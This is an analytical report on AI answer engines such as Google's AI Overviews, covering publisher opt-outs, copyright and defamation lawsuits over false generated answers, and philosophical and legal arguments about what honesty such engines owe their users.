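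Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*, argues that an opt-out gives publishers little control if they can't use it without losing traffic. But a low opt-out rate is hard to interpret. A publisher may stay because it values the links, which suggests that the opt-out works, or because leaving on its own would not bring back lost visitors, which suggests that it doesn't. The Commission will therefore learn more from publishers' reasons than from the number who leave.

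French publishers have appealed to two authorities over Google's AI Overviews. In August a press association asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews, according to *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 29 October, three months after AI Overviews launched in France, five associations announced a complaint to the European Commission. They published neither the complaint nor any traffic figures, so outsiders can't assess their evidence, as *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) notes. The complaint adds to the Commission's open investigation, which could end in binding changes or a fine of up to 10% of Google's global annual revenue.

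### Copyright in the answers

Copyright protects an article's wording but not its facts, so the gardening magazine can't use it to stop anyone from advising a six-week wait in different words. The magazine can object when an engine copies the article in order to write from it, and when the answer reproduces the article's wording or follows it closely.

The *New York Post* and Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, sued Perplexity in New York in October 2024, raising both objections. Perplexity argued that nobody owns publicly reported facts. In August 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case or move it to California, but that ruling was about where the case belonged, not the copyright claims. The *New York Times* brought a similar suit in December 2025.

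Perplexity is right that anyone may repeat a fact, and this makes the publishers' losses harder to use as evidence. American courts deciding whether copying is "fair use", and so lawful, consider whether it harms the market for the original. A generated answer can clearly replace a visit to an article, but copyright gives the publisher no claim to that visit if the reader stayed away because they had already learned the facts. Experiments on clicks don't separate visits lost to copied wording from visits lost to facts.

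Both suits also make trademark claims, which are publishers' most direct way to require accurate representation. The publishers allege that Perplexity has attributed invented text to them, which could mislead readers about who wrote it and damage the publishers' reputations. A trademark claim would fit the magazine's complaint that the engine credited it with a six-day wait, but it would be much less useful if the engine misreported the article without naming the magazine.

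A 2019 EU directive gave press publishers an additional right over online uses of their articles. The right does not cover links, very short extracts or bare facts. The Hungarian publisher Like Company relied on it when suing Google over a chatbot's summary of an article about a plan to keep dolphins near Lake Balaton. In 2025 a Hungarian court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice (C-250/25). The Hungarian court asked, among other things, whether an answer partly identical to a protected article counts as communicating that article to the public, and whether the chatbot's provider is responsible when a user's request prompts the text.

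A legal right doesn't guarantee payment, however. Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen told the CMA that the 2019 directive had let publishers refuse the use of their content or demand a fee, but that Google's stronger bargaining position had undermined the directive. They recommended compulsory licensing instead of an opt-out.

### When crawlers ignore instructions

A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages not to visit. The file is only a request and cannot stop a crawler that ignores it. In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, accused Perplexity of ignoring such requests. Cloudflare had created new sites and barred all crawlers from them. When it asked Perplexity about the sites' contents, Perplexity answered in detail. Cloudflare said some of the visits came from software that identified itself as an ordinary web browser.

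Perplexity denied the accusation. It said Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's, and that fetching a page to answer a user's question is different from crawling the web to build an index. The distinction has some logic, since nobody expects a person's browser to consult robots.txt. But a browser shows the person the publisher's own page, including the ads. A publisher trying to keep its articles out of generated answers has little reason to care whether the engine copied them in advance or after the user asked.

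An engine may also get a site's content without visiting the site. Reddit sued Perplexity and three data-collection companies in October 2025, alleging that they took its posts from Google's results pages. Reddit had published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and says its contents appeared in Perplexity within hours. The UK requirement bars Google from using workarounds to get withheld content, but it doesn't apply to Perplexity. The CMA still lets Google use open-source datasets containing such content if it was obtained legally, though publishers objected that this could defeat their opt-outs.

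### Licensing

Many large publishers have both sued AI companies and sold licenses to them. News Corp, which owns Dow Jones, signed a deal with OpenAI five months before Dow Jones sued Perplexity. The *New York Times* licensed its work to Amazon in May 2025, a few months before suing Perplexity. Lawsuits make it riskier for an engine to use articles without paying, and publishers can point to their licenses to show a court that a paying market exists.

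Besides money, a publisher negotiating a license could ask for links, fresher data on clicks or a process for correcting errors, none of which copyright law provides by itself. But these are private promises, and they help only publishers whose work an engine wants enough to negotiate for, which probably excludes the gardening magazine.

Google is testing payments to publishers whose content contributes significantly to some of its AI answers, according to Abu-Fadel. Google told the CMA that a similar standard was inherently difficult to apply. The two positions may be compatible, since a rough estimate could be enough to divide money among a few publishers but not to decide which links belong in every answer. Still, the trial suggests that Google can measure contributions at least some of the time.

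### The engines' side

The principle that no one owns facts protects everyone who writes, including journalists, who constantly repeat what other newspapers have reported. If the gardening magazine owned the six-week waiting period, other magazines would have to pay to mention it. This is a good reason not to make engines ask permission for every fact. It doesn't justify close copying, and it has no bearing on whether an engine should name its sources or report them correctly.

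Google also argues that its AI features help people find websites. It says that people who use them are more satisfied and search more often, and it has added more links within the text and labels for publications that users subscribe to. Summaries can introduce readers to sites they would not otherwise have found, but that doesn't compensate the sites that lose visitors. Agarwal and Sen's experiment found a large overall loss of clicks even after counting those on AI Overviews' own citations.

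The most serious objection to opt-outs is that they will make answers worse. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* warns that new controls must not leave Search fragmented or confusing. Grossman and colleagues found that the Gemini chatbot never cited Reuters or the BBC, which block Google-Extended. If reliable news sites and hospitals left AI Overviews too, the answers would rely more on the sites that remained and could get worse. The CMA considered a similar worry about training, and replied that Google has a very large index and can pay for content. That reply is fair for commercial publishers, because Google would have a reason to pay them if they left.

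The case for opting out is less convincing for health charities, which mostly want their advice to reach people. The MS Society, for example, published a page to correct an AI Overview about multiple sclerosis, and Google could not have used that page if the charity had opted out.

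## Who is legally responsible for a false answer?

Publishers have sued over material that answer engines take from their pages, and other people and companies have sued over false answers about themselves. The cases about false answers depend on whether the company running an answer engine is responsible for a false sentence as a newspaper would be, or has only the lighter responsibility that a search engine has for the pages it lists.

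### Why the law is lenient with search engines

In Germany the leniency comes from court rulings. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, ruled that nobody could reasonably expect a search engine to check pages before listing them. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, summarized the reasoning when it considered whether the same leniency covered AI Overviews. It said that people can't make sensible use of the web without search engines, and that a general duty to check pages would threaten the engines' existence. It also said that a search company usually has no contact with the people who wrote the pages, and so can't easily establish the facts.

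German law treats a search engine as an indirect contributor to any harm that a linked page does. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that an indirect contributor becomes liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The page's author is a direct contributor and doesn't have that protection.

In the United States, the protection comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This protection is stronger than the German rule, because a US search engine can generally keep showing a link even after a complaint. In 2016 a federal appeals court applied Section 230 to a case against Google brought by Colin O'Kroley, whose name appeared in a Google extract right after words about indecency with a child.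 His name and those words came from neighboring entries in a list of court cases. The extract was badly misleading, but O'Kroley lost because Google had copied the text from someone else's page.

A generated answer fits neither rule well. Section 230 doesn't protect a company from liability for information it helped create or develop. If an AI Overview closely paraphrases a defamatory page, Google can argue that the page's author provided the information. If the AI Overview adds an accusation that no page contains, Google can't attribute it to another author. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that the law would not protect AI-generated text, but the Court didn't rule on the point.

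### The Munich ruling

The plaintiffs in Munich were a publishing house and a subsidiary. In January 2026 someone searched for the name of the group's online shop, Verlagshaus24, together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It described subscription traps, ignored letters and frequent changes of name, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. A second search six days later produced similar accusations.

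Google's system had apparently confused the publishers with other companies. Both AI Overviews connected them to unrelated businesses and cited a law firm's warning that mentioned neither publisher.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and directed the lawyers to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced much the same answer, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Google's system eventually produced different answers, with a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

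On 28 May the court issued a preliminary injunction (case 26 O 869/26) ordering Google to stop making or spreading most of the accusations. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order did not award the publishers damages.

The judges first decided that the AI Overview was Google's own statement. The text answered the question in its own words, under its own headings, and added advice about what to do. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. Above all, none of the linked pages contained the text's claims that the publishers were connected with the other companies and often changed their names.

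The court then found that the reasons for protecting search engines did not apply. Google may not be able to check whether someone else's web page is true, but it can compare its own summary with the pages it is based on. Researchers make the same comparison when they audit citations. People also don't need AI Overviews to use the web, since the ranked links already let them find what they need.

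Google argued at the hearing that users can follow the links to check an AI Overview, and that they know not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that a false statement doesn't become lawful because a reader could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper front pages and online teasers, because many people read only those. The AI Overview made sense by itself and nothing in it suggested that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check. The court cited no data on this point, but Pew's finding that people rarely open cited sources supports it. The judges added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

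Finally, the court considered what would happen if Google had only a search engine's liability. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, because those pages did not contain the accusations. Google would have to act only if the violation was obvious, and a false business connection usually isn't obvious to an outsider. So the publishers would have had no effective way to stop the accusations.

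The injunction doesn't establish that the publishers treat their customers well. Google produced online reviews complaining about undelivered subscriptions and poor service. The court said that reviews don't prove their claims are true, and that none of these described people being tricked into subscribing. The publishers supplied a sworn statement about the link to the other companies, which was enough in interim proceedings because Google offered no substantial evidence against it.

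### Google's reply and the appeal

Google first responded that AI Overviews reflect information on the web and that people can "dig deeper and verify" (quoted in The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). The first point doesn't fit this case, because the accusations were not on the linked pages.

Google then said it would appeal and described the case as about "specific and narrow errors", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*. No decision on the appeal had emerged by early December 2026.

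Google's description is partly right. The court's strongest reason for attributing the text to Google was that the text contained claims found on none of the linked pages, and Xu and colleagues' audit suggests that most claims in AI Overviews have support. But the court also reasoned that Google controls the AI and that the AI uses its own words and structure, and both of those reasons apply to every AI Overview.

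If a higher court accepted only the narrower reason, Google would be directly liable for false claims that its sources don't contain, but perhaps not for repeating a source's false claim. If it accepted all of the Munich court's reasons, Google could also be directly liable for an accurate summary of a defamatory page. The Munich judges didn't have to choose, because the narrower and broader reasons led to the same result.

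### German rulings that favored Google

Four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, rejected a perfume company's claims over AI Overviews and AI Mode. When users asked for cheap imitations of well-known perfumes, the answers named the company's brands alongside products that copied their scents. EU trademark law applies only if a business controls the use of a brand and uses it in its own commercial communication. The judges found that the search engine's operator did not steer the content of the answers or give the impression that they were its own marketing.

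The two results are compatible. According to The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*, the Berlin answers seem to have summarized other websites fairly accurately, while the Munich answers contained a false connection that appeared on none of the linked pages. A company can also be responsible for a false accusation without using a trademark to sell its own goods.

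The courts' views on control are harder to reconcile. The Munich judges held that only Google can influence the AI, while the Berlin judges held that its operator doesn't steer what the answers contain. The Decoder criticizes the Berlin view because the operator chooses the model, its settings and the structure of the answers. That description is fair, but trademark law is mainly concerned with the choice to mention a particular perfume, which is different from controlling the system in general.

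Google had also won a case in Frankfurt in September 2025, PPC Land reports. Plastic surgeons had objected to an AI Overview about medical procedures, but the court found that the overview wasn't false when read in full. The judges accepted, however, that Google could in principle be liable for incorrect statements in AI Overviews.

Vetrugno groups the Frankfurt and Munich rulings with two others, from Hamburg and Hamm, and argues that German courts are converging on holding AI companies responsible for their systems' output. That conclusion looks premature given the Berlin ruling, which Vetrugno does not mention. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which created the protection for search engines and may therefore soon have to decide how far that protection extends to generated text.

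### Starbuck and Wolf River

Robby Starbuck, an American activist and filmmaker, sued Google for $15 million in October 2025. The complaint lists 22 statements about Starbuck that Google's AI products allegedly generated from August to October that year, many of them accusations of serious crimes. Google does not claim that the statements are true. The case involves Google's chatbots and other AI tools, so it isn't specifically about search answers.

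On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Delaware courts apply a deliberately low standard at this stage, assuming that the alleged facts are true and deciding only whether the plaintiff could possibly win. Google had argued that Starbuck failed to describe who received the statements, what damage they did, or any facts showing that Google acted with "actual malice".

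Both sides treated Starbuck as a public figure for this motion, so he will have to prove actual malice, meaning that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. This test is hard to apply to generated text because normally no employee reads an answer before the user does. Starbuck's most promising evidence is probably a pair of letters that Google's legal department received before any of the 22 statements appeared. If the letters identified the same accusations and Google did nothing, a jury might infer recklessness. The judge had not seen the letters and didn't know what they contained.

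Other parts of the complaint rely on the AI's description of itself. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI admitted to giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users, and to having an engineered bias against people like him. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system that he said constantly produced falsehoods. Adams replied that both admissions could conceivably be true and that the parties could investigate them later. The admissions are weak evidence, and Google's own records would be much better, because a model that generates false claims about crimes can also generate a false user count.

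Adams left the larger legal questions open (Claims Journal, 2026). Google had agreed to assume, for this motion only, that an AI's output can be defamatory. The opinion doesn't mention Section 230, so it doesn't settle whether that law protects generated answers.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 because Google's AI had described an attorney general's lawsuit against Wolf River. According to PPC Land, no such lawsuit existed. PPC Land's June 2026 account of the case mentions no ruling. Wolf River might have an easier task than Starbuck, because a plaintiff who isn't a public figure generally has to prove only negligence. An attorney general's lawsuit also leaves a public record, so Google could have checked whether this one existed.

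### What disclaimers do

A disclaimer can help a US defendant argue that no reasonable reader would have taken the answer as fact. It can also be evidence that the company did not act recklessly.

Both arguments helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which it won in a Georgia court in May 2025. ChatGPT had told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. OpenAI showed that the journalist had seen warnings about accuracy, and the court found that a reasonable reader in that position would not have believed the accusation. Walters argued that OpenAI was reckless because it knew ChatGPT could invent things, but he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false.

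Google relied on *Walters* in its motion against Starbuck. Adams refused to apply it because the Georgia court had ruled only after the parties gathered evidence. In Starbuck's case, nobody had yet shown what Google's disclaimer said, how prominent it was, or whether the people who received the statements saw it.

Even a prominent disclaimer may help a company less once it has received a specific complaint. A company can warn that AI can make mistakes without knowing about any particular one, but that warning is a much weaker defense if the company continues to publish an accusation after someone has identified it as false. Adams noted that Google had offered no case law on how a disclaimer would affect a claim of deliberate falsehood.

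The Munich ruling gives disclaimers less weight, since the court rejected the argument that users know not to trust AI blindly. But the judges also noted that the AI Overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable. A specific warning, such as "we found no page confirming this connection", might therefore protect the provider better than a general AI label, though the court didn't decide that.

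### Would engines stop answering questions about people?

A common objection is that this kind of liability would make engines too cautious. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by the German law firm Grünecker, warns that treating every generated answer as the search company's own statement could encourage overly restrictive moderation.

Suppose an AI Overview about a small roofing company earns Google $10 a year, and each year it has a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a false accusation that costs Google $50,000. The expected cost is $50 a year, so Google would do better to show only links, even though the answer would almost always be harmless. Users might lose a helpful answer, including a true warning about a dishonest roofer, but Google's calculation leaves out that loss.

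Complaints could make this worse. PPC Land describes German businesses systematically using complaint procedures under the EU's Digital Services Act to remove online reviews. A company that runs a scam could complain about an accurate AI Overview in the same way. The Munich court said Google's duty to check should extend beyond obvious violations, so Google would have to either investigate many disputed complaints or withdraw the answers, which would often be cheaper.

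An injunction also gives an answer engine's operator a reason to withhold answers. Because answers vary from one search to the next, deleting one doesn't prevent another from repeating the accusation. Google's safest way to comply would be to block AI Overviews for searches that include the company's name, as it did for certain health queries.

The objection is weaker than it first appears. When an engine withholds a generated answer about a roofer, users can still find the reviews and news reports in the ranked results. The engine can also reduce its risk without withholding the answer, by checking accusations against the cited pages and omitting any that the pages don't support. That check would have caught the false connection in Munich. Google argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the court noted that Google had offered no evidence.

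The Munich ruling is also less strict than "liability for every mistake" suggests. An injunction under German law doesn't require proof that Google was at fault, but it mainly obliges the company to stop showing the false statements. The judges left open whether Google has to check an answer before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained twice. If courts require a complaint first, a company that responds quickly would face much less legal risk.

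### Users who believe a false answer

These cases protect the people and companies that an answer describes. The Munich injunction rests on the publishers' right to their business reputation. It doesn't address whether Google owed anything to a reader who canceled a magazine subscription because of the AI Overview.

To win compensation for negligence, a user would generally have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care and that the false answer caused their loss. Older US law about books does not favor the user. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The court held that the publisher had no duty to investigate the book's accuracy. But the publisher had not written the book, so the ruling may be less helpful to a company whose own system writes the answer.

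The table shows how differently these rulings treat the subject of a false answer and the person who reads it.

| False answer | Person or company described | User who believes it |
|---|---|---|
| An honest shop runs a scam. | Can seek an injunction, as in Munich. | May avoid a good shop. The rulings offer no remedy. |
| A shop that runs a scam is trustworthy. | Benefits from the mistake. | May lose money. The rulings offer no remedy. |
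| A woman's liver result is normal, based on ranges for men. | The answer describes no one else. | May miss treatment. The rulings offer no remedy. |

Defamation law therefore gives an engine a financial reason to leave out accusations, including true ones, but no reason to avoid false reassurance. If an AI Overview described a fraudulent shop as trustworthy, the shop's customers could lose more than the Munich publishers did, and its owner would have no reason to complain.

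## What honesty does an answer engine owe its users?

A company can owe its users honesty even where the law gives them no remedy for a false answer. What it owes depends partly on what the engine does for them. Suppose a visitor asks a librarian how long to wait after using a certain herbicide before sowing grass, and the right answer is six weeks. If the librarian hands over a gardening manual that gives the wrong figure, the librarian has referred the visitor to a bad source. If the librarian answers "six days", the librarian has told the visitor something false, even if the mistake came from the same manual.

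The philosopher Thomas Simpson made a similar distinction for ranked results in his 2012 article *Evaluating Google as an Epistemic Tool*, which the Institute of Network Cultures reviewed under the same title that year. Simpson called a search engine a surrogate expert that vouches for who might be a good source, but not for what the source says. The reviewer called it a second-order informant because it informs people about informants.

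An answer engine both states that the wait is six weeks and points to pages. The reviewer noticed that Google's knowledge panels, which already stated facts directly at the time of the review, didn't fit Simpson's description.

### Is a machine's answer testimony?

Philosophers use "testimony" for any case of learning something from another person's word, such as a stranger's directions to the station. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI and testimony, notes that the usual definition requires an intention to communicate, which present AI systems probably lack. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) makes a related argument about sincere assertion, which on a common view also requires the speaker to believe the claim.

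If these arguments are right, an AI Overview is less like a librarian than like a thermometer, which can be inaccurate but not dishonest. The philosopher Miranda Fricker distinguishes informants, who are agents conveying information, from mere sources of information, which are states of affairs people can learn from.

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) applies Fricker's distinction to chatbots and argues that people ordinarily treat them as informants. Users argue with chatbots, get frustrated when they evade a question, and cite their answers in discussions. Companies encourage this by building systems that apologize and correct themselves. The paper exempts researchers and other careful users, who may treat every output as data to verify. Its evidence is partly introspective, and how people treat a machine doesn't settle what the machine is, since people also get angry at printers. But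 the behavior shows that users rely on chatbots much as they rely on a person's word.

*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses an announcement over an airport loudspeaker. If the announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it, the same words from a computer would seem to be one too. The paper allows that someone might call the computer's version a "quasi-assertion" because no intention lies behind it. But it suggests that the speaker's mental states may make no difference to how listeners gain knowledge from the words, as when passengers learn their gate number.

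The airport case also shows why a duty of honesty doesn't depend on philosophers agreeing about testimony. If the computer announces the wrong gate, passengers will rightly blame the airport, because it chose the system, invites them to rely on it, and can test it in ways they can't. The same is true of a company that runs an answer engine. The Munich court reached a similar legal conclusion when it treated an AI Overview as Google's own statement without deciding whether software can believe anything.

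An airport's computer reads gate numbers from a list that the airport maintains, but nobody at Google has read or approved the sentence about grass seed, so Google can't be lying when its system publishes it. Google can still be careless about what the system publishes, and it can mislead people about how the system produced an answer or how reliable such answers were in its own tests. A useful account of honesty for answer engines has to cover both.

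### Conduit, editor or adviser

*Speech Engines* (Grimmelmann, 2014), a law review article about ranked results, describes two rival theories of what a search engine is. The conduit theory treats it as a channel that should carry websites' speech to readers neutrally. The editor theory treats it as similar to a newspaper, choosing what deserves attention and expressing its own opinions. Google had found both useful. In 2006, when a website sued over its low ranking, a Google lawyer described the company's judgments about sites as "entirely subjective". In 2012, when a former German first lady sued over autocomplete suggestions attached to her name, Google attributed the suggestions to "several objective factors".

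Grimmelmann's own theory treats the search engine as an adviser, because users type queries to get advice on which websites to visit. Users can't monitor it well, because it has far more information about the web than they do. In one of the article's examples, an engine sends someone who wants a discount dingo to a shop that secretly pays it a 5% commission, and the user has no way to tell.

The law already deals with unequal relationships like this one by treating lawyers and investment advisers as fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first. Grimmelmann argued for applying similar ideas to search engines. A loyal engine would not let a conflict of interest shape its results, knowingly return worse results than it could, misuse what people reveal in their queries, or conceal important facts about how it generates results. Users could waive these protections, but only if they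 understood what they were giving up.

The theory's account of when a ranking is false is the part most relevant to answer engines. No ranking is objectively correct, because users want different things. But if an engine puts tomato.com first while knowing that most users would prefer tomato.org, it misrepresents its own judgment. An English court explained the principle in 1885, when it held that a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". Grimmelmann compared such rankings to credit ratings. Courts have allowed some fraud suits against rating agencies that allegedly didn't believe their own ratings, even though nobody could prove the ratings wrong.

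An answer engine can be dishonest whether or not its language model has beliefs, because the operator's own test results can supply the knowledge that dishonesty requires. Suppose a company's internal checks find that a quarter of its answers about drug doses have no support in the cited pages, and it keeps presenting answers about doses as confidently as film release dates. No employee has lied about any particular dose, but the company has conveyed more confidence than it knows to be justified, and its records would prove it.

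Grimmelmann's ideal adviser finds the information and lets the user decide what to do with it. An answer engine also leaves that decision to the user, but only after selecting which sources to treat as correct. Grimmelmann was already worried that people treated a page as authoritative because Google listed it first, and that Google wanted to answer questions such as "What job shall I take?"

Tushnet (2013), in notes on a discussion of the adviser theory, recorded the objection that if trust is enough to create a fiduciary, it is hard to limit who counts as one. Even the review site Yelp might qualify. Perhaps Yelp doesn't owe its readers everything that a lawyer owes a client, but it would be deceiving them if it secretly sold places in its rankings. A duty not to deceive people who rely on a service can apply very widely without imposing all of a lawyer's duties on every website.

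Loyalty to the user can't be the whole standard, however. Someone who searches for proof that vaccines are a hoax may be most satisfied by an answer that claims to provide it. Munton's *Answering machines* (2022) argues that some norms of knowledge apply to search engines whether or not following them satisfies the person searching. Simpson proposed one such norm, objectivity, which requires the order of results to reflect a defensible judgment about how relevant the available material is. If a third of the world's important philosophers are French, a list of important philosophers that puts all the French ones at the bottom violates this norm.

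Simpson thought personalized results were a particular threat to objectivity because people already favor information that confirms their beliefs. Only "epistemic saints", who look up the opposing view every time, would be safe. A generated answer increases the risk because it may mention none of the alternatives that a user could still find further down a biased list.

### The dispute over direct answers

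Researchers were debating whether search engines should answer questions directly before the technology worked well. *Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021), a proposal from Google Research, started from the idea that people with a question want to talk to an expert but have to settle for a list of references. A ranked list offers several possible answers and leaves users with the mental effort of choosing between them. The paper proposed replacing the search index with a single model trained on the whole collection of pages. The model would write an answer and support each assertion with a link, as a well-made Wikipedia article does. Today's answer engines write answers but still rely on a search index.

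Metzler and colleagues called the language models of 2021 dilettantes because the models made things up and couldn't cite documents to support what they wrote. They thought a good response would draw on authoritative sources, show where its information came from, avoid bias, represent diverse perspectives, and use a language and words the reader understands.

Potthast, Hagen and Stein's *The dilemma of the direct answer* (2021) acknowledges that users seem to prefer direct answers but argues that the drawbacks are greater than they first appear. The dilemma is that users must choose between convenience and diligence.

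Whether an answer engine's convenience outweighs its errors depends on the user. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engine answers herbicide questions correctly 85% of the time. An experienced gardener who spends ten minutes comparing pages gets the right answer 95% of the time, and a beginner who trusts the first plausible page gets it 70% of the time. With the engine, the beginner is right more often and saves some effort. The gardener saves ten minutes but is three times as likely to be wrong, which isn't worth it if the mistake would ruin a lawn.

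Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, rejected Metzler and colleagues' proposal. Their technical argument was that language models only manipulate the form of language and do not reason. That claim has aged badly, because current models reason well, and answer engines also give them retrieved pages to work from. But the paper's main objections are about how people use search, and a better model doesn't automatically resolve them.

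A direct answer makes a question seem settled. In 2021 Google responded to a search for the ugliest language in India with an extract that named Kannada, which about 40 million people speak. Greater accuracy would not have helped, because the question has no correct answer. Shah and Bender argue that a system should challenge a false assumption like the one in this question, since answering the question implicitly accepts it.

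They also object that blending sources hides the differences between them. For example, an American might search for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse without knowing that the right number depends on their hospital or insurance plan. A human information specialist would probably know this and ask. A list of links would at least show the names of different health organizations, so the person might notice that the number varies. A generated answer could give one number and leave out who is allowed to call it.

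The best reply to the nurse example is that an answer engine can ask the same question as the human specialist. Unlike a list of links, a conversational product such as AI Mode can find out which insurer the person has before giving a number. This reply works only if the system detects that the answer depends on something the person hasn't mentioned. Systems sometimes miss this, as the AI Overview that gave liver test ranges for men shows.

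Bender has continued to oppose answer engines even as the products have improved. *Information literacy and chatbots as search* (2024), a newsletter post, maintains that neither language models nor chatbots are a good technology for finding information. In 2022, Bender told MIT Technology Review that it was "infantilizing" to imagine that people get information by asking an expert who simply hands it to them.

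Adults often get information as a single answer. A patient who asks a pharmacist whether two medicines are safe together wants an answer rather than a list of sources. Many people also lack the time or skill to compare sources, or can't read the language the best page is in. Without a generated answer, they may rely on whichever page they open first. Metzler and colleagues had such readers in mind when they asked for plain wording and translation.

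Shah and Bender cite some of the same people as a reason for caution. People with limited literacy who use voice interfaces and people who search across languages, for example, may have particular trouble judging where an answer came from. Both arguments are sound. The people who gain most from a direct answer are often the least able to detect a bad one, so they depend most on the operator's honesty.

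The objection about learning is harder to answer. Shah and Bender value what people discover while searching, including things they didn't set out to find. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, people who had learned from AI summaries went on to write less helpful advice, which gives the objection some support. A pharmacist's yes or no is enough for someone taking two medicines but not for someone studying pharmacy, and an answer engine often can't distinguish between the two.

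### How much truth to require

*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) distinguishes honest systems, which state what they believe, from truthful ones, which avoid stating falsehoods. Outsiders can't easily find out what a model believes, so the paper concentrates on the model's statements. It proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognized this. The AI Overview that gave a film's release year as 2024, although one of its sources gave 2023, might be an example if 2024 was wrong. Repeating an error found in every reference book probably wouldn't count as negligent.

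In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell propose a legal duty on language model providers to reduce "careless speech", meaning plausible and confident output that contains factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Each mistake may be too small for anyone to complain about, but the damage to shared knowledge accumulates. Such a duty could cover harm that defamation law does not, such as harm from a misleading answer about liver tests.

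Any legal duty of truth requires someone to decide what is true. Evans and colleagues warned that political interests could capture the bodies that make this decision, and Wachter and colleagues wanted open, democratic processes. Even without political pressure, a regulator would struggle with a question such as what people with pancreatic cancer should eat, because reputable health organizations give conflicting advice.

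A duty to match the evidence is easier for a regulator to enforce than a duty to be correct. An inspector can compare a sentence with the page it cites without deciding which hospital is right about diet. But the advice to eat rocks would pass that inspection, so the operator also needs to take reasonable care in choosing which pages to treat as evidence. Satire and paid promotion can usually be identified without an official ruling on the truth.

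AI companies' published rules mostly cover how a model should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to mislead users by deliberately stating falsehoods or withholding information that would change the user's understanding. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 rules out even white lies and asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Google's content policies for AI Overviews are a different kind of rule, since an overview can contain an ordinary factual mistake without breaking them.

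An answer engine needs honesty rules for the whole product, not just the model, because other parts also affect what users believe. Separate software may choose the source pages, attach links after the model finishes writing, and place advertisements near the answer. The model could follow every honesty rule and the finished page could still mislead users about where a claim came from.

### Six duties and their limits

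The most basic duty is to assert only what the evidence supports. The title of *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) states a strict version of this duty for machines that address the public. The paper calls its rule "Brouwerian", after the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that nobody is entitled to assert a mathematical statement without a way to prove it.

An answer engine's duty of honesty should allow it to draw conclusions that its sources support in combination, provided it shows the steps. A rule that limited it to what individual sources state would forbid useful answers. Suppose one page recommends waiting six weeks after using a herbicide before sowing, and another says bluegrass takes three weeks to sprout. Neither page says to expect grass in about nine weeks, but the inference is sound, and a reader can follow it if the answer gives both figures. The duty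 should also cover the assumptions in a question, so that an engine doesn't name an ugliest language just because a user asked for one.

An engine should also cite the page it relied on. Identifying that page can be hard, as Google has argued, and there is a case for deliberately citing a different one. If the model took the six-week wait from a blog, the herbicide's label would be a better place for the reader to confirm it.

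Both difficulties are real, but neither justifies presenting the two kinds of link as the same. An engine could mark which pages it wrote from and which are places to check, and flag any claim for which it found no page. Metzler and colleagues warned in 2021 that if citations were added in a separate step, the text and its links might not match. They also wanted users to know whether a page was the primary source and, if not, what the primary source was. In the herbicide example, that information would lead the reader from the blog to the label.

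Summaries have to leave things out, which makes it harder to say exactly which qualifications an answer engine must keep. An answer that kept every exception would be as long as the pages it summarized, and fewer people would read it. A workable test is whether leaving out a condition would change what a substantial group of readers ought to do. By that standard, the liver test answer should clearly keep "for adult men" but can omit a note that laboratories differ in their third decimal place. A November 2025 discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, identified the loss of context as a risk of answer engines, according to the Open Data Institute.

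Sometimes the missing condition is an assumption about the user. The Institute of Network Cultures' reviewer argued that good informants state the substantive assumptions behind their conclusions, and that personalized search often fails to. An engine can reasonably assume that someone searching for restaurants wants nearby ones. But if it assumes that a gardener lives in a cool climate, it should state that assumption in the answer, because its advice on when to sow could be wrong elsewhere.

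Showing material disagreement badly can make an answer worse. Metzler and colleagues wanted answers to cover both sides of controversial topics in a fair and balanced way. Shah and Bender replied that a question-answering system has the same responsibility as a journalist to avoid false balance, or presenting a fringe idea as the equal of a well-supported one. They added that users learn little from hearing that several views exist unless they also learn how widely each is supported and by what kinds of sources.

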